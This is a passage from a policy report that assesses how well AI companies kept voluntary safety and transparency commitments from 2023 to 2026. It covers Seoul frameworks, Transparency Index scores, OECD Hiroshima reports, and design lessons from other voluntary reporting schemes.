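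Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's existing business practices were closer to the commitments. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models, supports this. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to it, and they had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. If signing early explained the high scores, Inflection should have done better. But Inflection is only one company, and it was unusual because Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

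Forum membership also earned companies points directly, mainly on the indicator for sharing information about risks. But that indicator and the one for sharing information with other companies are together worth under seven percentage points, far less than the gap.

The promises did not suit all signatories equally. Several companies in the September group mainly used or supplied services for other firms' models, so they had few weights of their own to protect. The largest gap between the groups was on rewards for reporting flaws (71% versus 6%), which are easier for a big technology company with an established security team to offer. The gap was much smaller on the only promise that required publication (76% versus 61%).

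Other evidence reflects less well on the later signatories. Wang and colleagues name eight companies that had publicly discussed how they were meeting the commitments. They are all seven of the July group and only Salesforce from the September group. A company of any size could have published such an account. The later signatories may have made less effort, or they may have seen little point in publishing one when attention was on OpenAI and Google.

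The companies' own accounts were not always reliable. Meta counted its public model documents as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic's page was more useful because it listed each commitment beside the actions the company had taken.

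The type of company probably explains more of the gap than the date of signing, although the two overlap too much to separate properly. The study scored each company only once and did not include companies that never signed, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what any company did, or whether companies that started well later did less to meet them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

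In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a more specific pledge at the AI Seoul Summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists the 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, whereas the White House list had been almost entirely American.

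Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks from its most advanced models, by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to:

- set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable
- explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds
- describe what the company would do if a model reached one

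In the extreme case, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could change their approach later, but had to publicly explain why.

Unlike the 2023 commitments, the pledge set a deadline and called for a product that anyone could look for. It still named nobody to check the results and set no penalty. Independent groups did the checking, mainly METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models.

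Four more companies joined after the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that new names were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The four, which appear on METR's list but not the original, were 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia.

### Who published a framework

By March 2025, about a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI's was still a draft, and the company did not publish a final version until August, about six months late.

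| Status in March 2025 | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 10: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | 2: Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | 2: IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | 4: Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 2: 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document met the promise as METR interpreted it.

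METR's list in December 2025 had the same 12 companies, the same six that had published nothing, and the same two in between. The pledge seems to have prompted companies to publish only around its deadline. Every company that published had done so, at least in draft, by about a month after the summit, and none of the others caught up during the rest of the year. Nothing further was due, so companies that hadn't published faced no more embarrassment in December than in March.

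The Seoul pledge can have led to at most nine of the 12 frameworks, because three companies had adopted theirs before it. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

The commitments applied only to models that match or exceed the most advanced, but signatories promised to publish a framework whether or not they had such a model. Cohere, Magic and Naver published frameworks even though they are much smaller than Google or Microsoft. A company that published nothing might argue that its models were not advanced enough to need a framework, but that is hard to reconcile with its decision to sign. Some important developers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed, so even full compliance would have left gaps.

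### What the frameworks committed companies to do

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, criticised the results and rated each company in February 2025. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* summarises its findings. The group did credit several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and models that deceive people.

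The fullest assessment came from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%.

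The scores are low partly because companies were judged against a demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. A fairer benchmark is the 51% that a company would have scored by copying the best existing practice on every criterion, which is nearly three times the median. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, so that score deserves some caution.

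Many of the weaknesses matter even without the aviation standard, because the Seoul text itself asked for more:

- The commitments require that outsiders, or at least someone, be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies tended to describe the risk they would accept with words such as "severe", without saying what would count.
- The commitments require a company to stop if it cannot control a risk. Most frameworks said only that it "may consider" pausing, or would pause "as appropriate".
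- The commitments ask companies to explain the role of outsiders in assessing their models. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

This study also assessed companies' documents and not their conduct, so a company with good internal practices but a thin framework would score badly, while one that ignored its own detailed framework would score well. xAI shows that the second risk is real. It released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

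### Frameworks that changed

In December 2025, METR's list gave an update date for only four of the 12 frameworks: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight companies were still using their original text. A company can review its framework and decide to keep it, as Microsoft might have done under its promise of six-monthly reviews, so the lack of an update does not necessarily mean neglect. The four companies that revised their frameworks were among the leading developers, and not all of their revisions strengthened them.

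xAI's changes are the easiest to describe. Its draft of February 2025 promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. The final version in August said only that xAI might give approved outsiders fuller versions of what it published. Under the draft the company would have notified law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, and under the final text it "may" do so. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. In between, in July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattack skills, according to an analysis that Stelling and colleagues cite.

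Google DeepMind's framework became vaguer between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 defined one threshold partly as AI doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 referred to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw the process with "appropriate governance function". It allowed the company to consider how much a model would add to the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. However, the framework was the only one of the 12 to cover all four of the main areas of risk that the study looked for.

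OpenAI's first framework, published as a "beta", included a team dedicated to finding new kinds of risk, but the later version dropped that commitment. Stelling and colleagues note that none of the 12 companies now has a proper process for finding such risks.

A company can have good reasons to revise its safety framework. Companies wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much experience using them, and some early thresholds may have been badly chosen. The Seoul commitments let companies change course if they explained why. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind and xAI did not give clear reasons for weakening their frameworks. Without those reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or found the old text inconvenient.

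### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more often than any other company, and has explained the changes in more detail. The first version, in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

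When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its safety policy in October 2024, it admitted several lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It also extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model.

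Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's announcement gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards without help from governments and the rest of the industry. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

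This is the free-riding problem from the perspective of a company that complies. If one developer pauses and others overtake it, the pause hurts that developer and may do little for the public. But almost any company could use the same reasoning to excuse itself from almost any burdensome promise. This reasoning also removes what made the first version unusual, since a commitment that lapses when rivals behave badly gives the least protection when it is most needed.

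Anthropic added new kinds of reporting at the same time. Version 3.0 of its policy requires it to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and will grade its own progress against them. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the risk reports. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its board, the power to approve the choice of reviewers. The policy had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

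Whether Anthropic's policy decayed depends on the measure. The company updated it more often, and now promises to tell the public more and at regular intervals. But its promises about what it will do have become weaker on the point that mattered most to critics. Anthropic kept the Seoul commitment to explain changes, but the new text probably no longer meets the commitment to stop when safeguards fall short. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause if it chooses, which any company can do without a policy.

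Anthropic has provided more material for comparing commitments over time than any other signatory, which makes it look worse than companies that promised little and never changed their promises. Cohere's framework, for example, scored 8% and had not been revised by December 2025, so it shows no decline. Laws in California and the European Union have begun to require frameworks from some of these companies, so later changes will not be purely voluntary.

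### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a new voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

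Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in both 2023 and 2024, are not among the six. The new promises cover fewer companies than the 20 that signed at Seoul, but the drop does not show that companies lost interest, since these are separate schemes with different sponsors and demands.

The Accord originally contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed to dates on 3 December, at a meeting with the government's AI task force. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, covers the meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines from the White House's statement.

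| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, appoint an outside auditor, and announce a dated roadmap for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and aim to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

Some of these steps address the most obvious gaps in the Seoul frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at 10% each for their commitments to outside audits, and found that two of the 12 companies, OpenAI and Naver, had a clear role for a board committee on risk. Anthropic and OpenAI already had some outside review, so the other companies would have to change more to meet the Accord.

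The pledges give dates but few other details. Stan notes that they remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The list does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings, and the promise about the board committee is only to "aim" to meet. A company could meet every deadline without outsiders learning much more than that it had hired an auditor and published a roadmap.

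The sponsor may be more active this time. The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is less clear how far the threat of regulation backs such warnings. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as considering whether to turn the Accord into binding rules.

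As of early December 2026, none of the deadlines has passed, so there is no record of compliance to assess. The first evidence will be whether all six companies name an auditor by the end of December. Better evidence would be how much access the auditors get and whether the companies still employ them a year later.

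## How AI companies' public disclosures changed from year to year

Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories only once. Determining whether companies become more or less open requires measuring the same companies repeatedly, and few researchers have done so. The longest series of such measurements is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

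### What the index counts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with a point for each one the company satisfies by making information public. The score measures how open a company is about its model, not how safe the model is. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, including training data, computing power and energy use. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company tested it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and what the company forbids.

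| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the evidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team, from public sources | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports written for the index | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six | 41 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports, which could include information they had never published. Companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Some of this information was easy to supply, since several companies only confirmed that they had used no human labour to create training data. The public learned more in 2024 mostly because companies were asked to report.

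A company's effort also affects its score after the initial scoring. In 2025, two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. The team then sent every company its draft result, and the companies' replies and corrections raised scores by almost ten points on average.

### Who stopped writing reports

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that its response rate fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers the index team contacted wrote reports. In 2025, seven of 23 did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. All seven had also written reports in 2024. The rate fell partly because the team contacted more companies, but the number of reports also halved.

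The seven that stopped did so in different ways:

- Anthropic and Mistral wrote no report, so the team compiled one for each. Anthropic still discussed its draft score with the team at length.
- Microsoft declined, and Stability AI did not reply.
- Adept, Aleph Alpha and BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, are not among the developers that Wan and colleagues name as contacted. The team covered only companies that had released a foundation model in 2025, and Aleph Alpha had changed its business model.

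Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Nvidia and 01.AI also declined. One company told the team that it wasn't an AI developer, and another that its staff were too busy. A third said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses. That is a weak excuse, because the three highest scorers in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

The team scored six companies that had not written reports because it considered them too important to omit. It named most of the others that did not take part, as CDP can do with companies that ignore its questionnaire, but did not score them. Microsoft therefore avoided a ranking by declining to take part, while Mistral received 18 out of 100. A low score probably attracts more attention than an absence, although the unravelling argument predicts that readers would assume the worst about an unscored company.

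### Why the average fell by 17 points

Nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025. The team had also scored six of them in 2023.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
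| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The nine companies scored in both years averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of about six points. The rest of the fall in the overall average came from changes in which companies the team scored. The five companies scored only in 2024 averaged about 63, and the four added in 2025 averaged 21.5. Of those four, Alibaba scored 26, DeepSeek 32, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each.

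| Source of the fall in the average | Points |
|---|---|
| Five companies with above-average scores left the index | 2.6 |
| The nine continuing companies scored lower | 6.1 |
| Four low-scoring companies entered | 8.5 |
| Total | 17.2 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore don't show whether any company became less open. The newcomers' low scores still matter for judging how open the industry is, since DeepSeek and Alibaba are among its most influential developers.

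The average fall of six points among the nine companies also depends heavily on a few with large changes. The average fall is about two points without Mistral and almost 11 without IBM. Seven of the nine scored lower, and the median change was Google's fall of six points.

The remaining fall has three overlapping explanations. The first is that fewer companies wrote their own reports. In 2025 the companies that wrote their own averaged 54, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the team compiled. A company can reveal unpublished facts in its own report, such as how it organises its staff, whereas the team can find only what is already public. The team did search more thoroughly than in 2023, using an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The agent found additional information on about 13 indicators per company and missed some on about eight.

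But companies that decline to write reports may also be less open to begin with. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on things that are public by nature, such as downloadable model weights. Companies that wrote their own reports satisfied 4.6 on average, and the others 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so both explanations probably hold.

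The comparison is cleaner among the seven companies that wrote reports in both years. Their average score fell only from 56 to 54. Five of the seven scored lower, but large gains at IBM and Writer offset most of their declines.

Harder indicators are another explanation. The team kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, altered 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by saying that its model could do "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The team relaxed some other indicators. For example, a company can now earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information and naming the supplier. The changes probably lowered scores overall, but nobody knows by how much. Scoring the 2024 reports under the new indicators would be the best way to find out, but the team has not published such scores.

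### Information that companies withdrew

The remaining explanation is that companies actually withdrew information. Wan and colleagues found clear examples by comparing what the same companies wrote about the same subjects at different times.

| Company | In 2024 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text) | Did not |
| OpenAI | Named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power | Did not |
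| Meta | Gave the type and number of chips it used for training | Gave the type and the total hours of use, but not the number |
| Amazon | Explained how it would tell customers about new versions | Said it did not publish a versioning policy for its new models |
| Mistral | Released its flagship model's weights | Kept its new flagship's weights private |

A total score on the index can mislead because it can rise even when a company withholds information it used to disclose. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training used 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it gave a wide estimate of carbon emissions. In 2025 it withheld all three figures and pointed to its suppliers' sustainability programmes, but its score that year was 66, up from 25 in 2023.

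Some companies disclosed less after they changed products. Mistral's 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and its 2025 score was for Medium 3, whose weights it did not release. Mistral had not deleted anything about the older model, but the public knew much less about the one it was now promoting. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that described which behaviours the model should avoid. It published no such report for Llama 4, although it issued a model card that reported some safety tests.

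OpenAI's decline was partly due to less detailed disclosure. Its document for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse and how the company warned, suspended or banned users. The equivalent for o3, the model the team scored in 2025, contained little about enforcement.

Companies became more willing to say that they were withholding information. Google did so for 30 indicators, and argued that computing power figures, combined with other facts, could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Anthropic cited commercial confidentiality for 27 indicators. Wan and colleagues also think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. In the costly disclosure model, such lawsuits raise the cost of disclosing.

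Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

The six companies scored every year averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. The average rose overall, although the harder indicators make the size of the gain uncertain. The companies' ranking almost reversed, as Meta and OpenAI went from the most open of the six in 2023 to the least open in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic moved up to first and second.

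There is no known 2026 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In July 2026, Stanford CRFM's page still presented the December 2025 results as the latest. The second edition came seven months after the first, and the third came 19 months after the second, so the current gap does not indicate that the project has ended.

### The Hiroshima reports

The number of reports to the G7, a group of large advanced economies, has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened a framework for reporting on the code. The original version had 39 questions on how an organisation finds and manages risks, governs itself and labels AI-generated content.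 The OECD publishes the answers in full without checking them.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* required organisations to submit a new report at least every 12 months, but the announcement of the final version (OECD, 2026) only invited them to update their reports annually.

The following totals come from the OECD's online list. An American entry without a visible name is counted as Google's in each year.

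| | 2025 | 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| From organisations that had reported in 2025 | – | 16 |
| From new organisations | 25 | 19 |
| From organisations based in Japan | 9 | 8 |
| From organisations based in the United States | 7 | 7 |
| From organisations based in France | 0 | 10 |

The number of participating organisations rose by 40%, although nine of the first 25 did not return. The growth came largely from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the revised framework. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and several small software firms.

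The nine that did not return are ABEJA, AI21 Labs, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small research and education service. It is too early to count all of them as departures. ABEJA, Amazon and Milestone filed their first reports in October and November 2025, so none was more than about five weeks late by 19 November 2026. TELUS Digital may have left reporting to its parent company, TELUS, which did return. The other five last reported in March or April 2025.

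Pledges were a poorer guide to which organisations would report in 2026 than in 2025. When the framework first launched, 13 companies promised to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, and all of them did, though Amazon was six months late. In May 2026 the OECD named about 55 organisations that had promised to complete the new version, but only about 20 of them were listed as having reported by 19 November. Amazon, Capgemini, Mistral, SoftBank and Zalando were among those missing. Their reports may still arrive, since the OECD accepts them at any time, but it had encouraged organisations to file by 1 September for its next review.

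Coverage of leading developers fell slightly. Wan and colleagues list 22 developers they contacted for the 2025 index. Six of these reported to the OECD in 2025: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five reported in 2026, as AI21 Labs and Amazon dropped out and Cohere joined. Meta and xAI appear in neither round. If a sponsor opens a scheme to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, participation can therefore grow strongly while fewer of the companies that build the most powerful models report.

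### What the Hiroshima answers contained

For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others involved. They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave results, and often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned. This was partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how.

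The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest, while Anthropic's had 10 pages and OpenAI's 30, according to the annex by Bogen and colleagues. Length is a rough measure of disclosure, because a third of the organisations relied heavily on links. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), most answers are links to sections of the company's website. The website may contain more than another company's full answer, but Anthropic can change it at any time, so a reader in 2027 could not reliably reconstruct what the company was telling the public in April 2025.

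Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have and relied on documents they had published elsewhere. Pointing to existing documents could save work for a company that receives many similar requests, but defeats the purpose of a common questionnaire.

The OECD revised the questions before the second round. Version 2.0 separates model developers, companies that build applications, and organisations that only use AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It covers newer technology such as AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and offers a simpler form for smaller firms. The changes address several of the criticisms but make it harder to compare a company's 2026 answers with its 2025 ones. No known analysis compares whether the 16 returning organisations wrote more or less than before.

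### Missing and late safety reports

Neither series has an entry for every new model. Companies describe new models in model cards, also called system cards, which are the usual way they keep their promise to the White House to publish reports. In spring 2025, two of the largest signatories released models without model cards.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it the company's most capable model. Google had not published a safety report by 9 April, when Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported critics' view that the company had broken its promises. Google published a model card later that month.

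OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* quotes a spokesperson explaining that it was "not a frontier model". That distinction is reasonable for a model weaker than one the company has already tested, but GPT-4.1 outperformed some existing models at programming, and OpenAI made the judgement itself.

A similar argument arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on a problem. Its score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* asked whether the company had published any. A spokesperson first replied that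 the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further safety tests before the launch.

OpenAI and Google both argued that the promise did not apply to the release in question. A company that can decide which releases count as significant can technically keep its promise while reporting on fewer releases. The problem grows as companies improve products through updates and longer reasoning time as well as by training new models.

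These cases show that reports were sometimes late or missing, but not how often. There is no known list of every major release since 2023 with the date of its safety report. Such a list would be fairly easy to compile from public announcements, and it would show whether delays are becoming longer or more common.

### Longer reports on fewer subjects

Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies they scored in 2025 published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Good results on ability tests help sell a model, while a published risk may help someone suing the company.

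*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined what developers reported about their models' effects on society when they released them. Reporting fell over time, especially on environmental impact and bias. It also became less frequent and less detailed across successive models from the same developer, so the arrival of new companies that report little cannot fully explain the decline. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the workers who label data and moderate content.

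Other kinds of safety information expanded. *Silent Updates* (2026) reviewed nine providers and found that seven published numerical safety results and six compared safety between versions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 was more than 200 pages long. In August 2026 Anthropic also published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, in which it disclosed that it had developed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Companies normally publish a system card only when they release a model, so the public would not otherwise have had this information.

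Repeated requests can also lead companies to disclose more. Eleven of the 16 White House signatories scored zero for the security of their model weights, but eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described their protections. Wan and colleagues say that some did so because the team had asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not show exactly how much disclosure improved.

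These findings suggest that leading developers report more on severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and less on the resources that go into their models and the models' social harms. A company may therefore publish longer safety reports while withdrawing other information.

Documentation is sparser outside the leading language models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that technical subjects appeared in more than 90% of 100 model cards, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. *Position* (2026) checked 14 widely used image and video generators and found no public model card for several popular ones, including Midjourney, Pika and Luma. Only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety, though the study notes that a company may have safeguards it has not documented. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures,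 study finds* reports that the developers of just four of 30 leading AI agents had published a system card for the agent itself. Each study covers a single point in time, so none shows whether the gaps are widening.

Even a thorough safety report can go out of date when the model behind a product changes. *Silent Updates* points out that some of the names developers use to request a model always lead to its newest version. DeepSeek used one such name for a series of different systems over 19 months. A customer may therefore read a report on one version while using another.

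Broader ratings also show companies moving in different directions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades developers on their safety practices as well as on what they publish. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more kinds of outside testers. Anthropic ranked first overall with only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta's rise is compatible with its 29-point fall in the Transparency Index, because the two ratings measure different things and the Transparency Index had scored Llama 4, a model from the previous year.

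## Which rules keep companies reporting

AI companies disclosed more to the Transparency Index when they answered its questions themselves, so the way a sponsor asks affects what it learns. Sponsors can set reporting dates, name the companies that don't report, bring in outside checkers and expel members. Governments can threaten or pass a law. Most of these remedies create worse consequences for companies that don't report, but a company can escape them by leaving a voluntary scheme.

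### Reporting dates

If a scheme sets a fixed date for reporting, a company that doesn't report has missed a deadline, which the sponsor can count and the company has to explain. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-convened group of banks that pledged to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, set its members a series of deadlines. Each bank had 18 months from joining to set its first targets, and 36 months to set targets for all or most of the high-emitting industries it lent to.

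According to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *2024 Progress Report*, 97% of the banks that had reached the 18-month date by the end of May 2024 had set targets. Completion rates were lower for harder tasks. About four-fifths of the 50 banks that had reached the 36-month date had covered the required industries. Of the 91 banks due to publish a transition plan, which explains how a bank will meet its targets, 65% had done so. The banks supplied these figures, and the alliance did not audit them.

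A single deadline produces one burst of reports, as happened with the Seoul commitments. To keep information current, a scheme needs recurring deadlines.

Recurring deadlines create paperwork even in years when nothing has happened. If revising a VSSA every year took a quarter of the effort that NHTSA estimates for writing one, it would cost each company about $17,650 a year, and some would decide the report was not worth it. A cheaper rule would let a company confirm in one dated sentence that its last report is still accurate. That would be enough to distinguish Aurora's continuing project from Apple's cancelled one on NHTSA's index.

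### Naming companies that stay silent

Publishing the names of companies that don't report makes it harder for them to pass off bad news as having nothing to disclose. CDP and the UN Global Compact can both name such companies.

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance made missed commitments only partly visible. It published a table of members, their deadlines and the industries in which each had set targets, so readers could see any blanks. But it warned that a blank did not prove a bank had missed its commitment, because the table had a cut-off date. Under the alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023), a bank that fell short first had a private discussion with the alliance's staff, who could agree a new timetable. A bank that wanted to leave gave a week's notice, and the alliance took its name off the public list.

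A member about to appear on a list of late reporters can quietly resign first, which weakens the list. Sponsors can address this by keeping a public record of former members, as the Global Compact does, or by naming eligible companies whether or not they ever joined, as CDP does, though this second method requires knowing which companies are eligible.

Naming companies that do not report takes little effort, but no study cited here isolates its effect. Most companies that CDP contacts still do not respond, which means many are willing to accept the embarrassment.

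### Outside checks and expulsion

Dates and lists show whether a company has reported, but not whether the report is true. Staff at the Net-Zero Banking Alliance compared each bank's public targets with the alliance's criteria at the 18-month and 36-month dates. The alliance said this review "does not constitute assurance" and encouraged banks to hire someone to provide it. Outside checks don't guarantee better results either. Studies of Responsible Care found no clear fall in emissions or accidents after the chemical industry made outside certification compulsory. An audit of how a company manages its work is a weak substitute for an audit of the numbers it publishes, but auditing the numbers costs more, and small members are least able to afford it.

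Expelling members that don't report helps enforce the other rules, but it increases reporting only if the threat of removal persuades other members to file.

Sponsors also have reasons to avoid expelling members. At the banking alliance, a steering group of 12 member banks and one UN representative made the decision. It could declare a bank "inactive" for up to six months before deciding whether to reinstate or remove it. Members paid annual fees, so each expulsion would have reduced the alliance's income as well as its membership. The rules did require a bank on the steering group to abstain if the case might set a precedent for its own shortcomings.

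### Watching companies and threatening them

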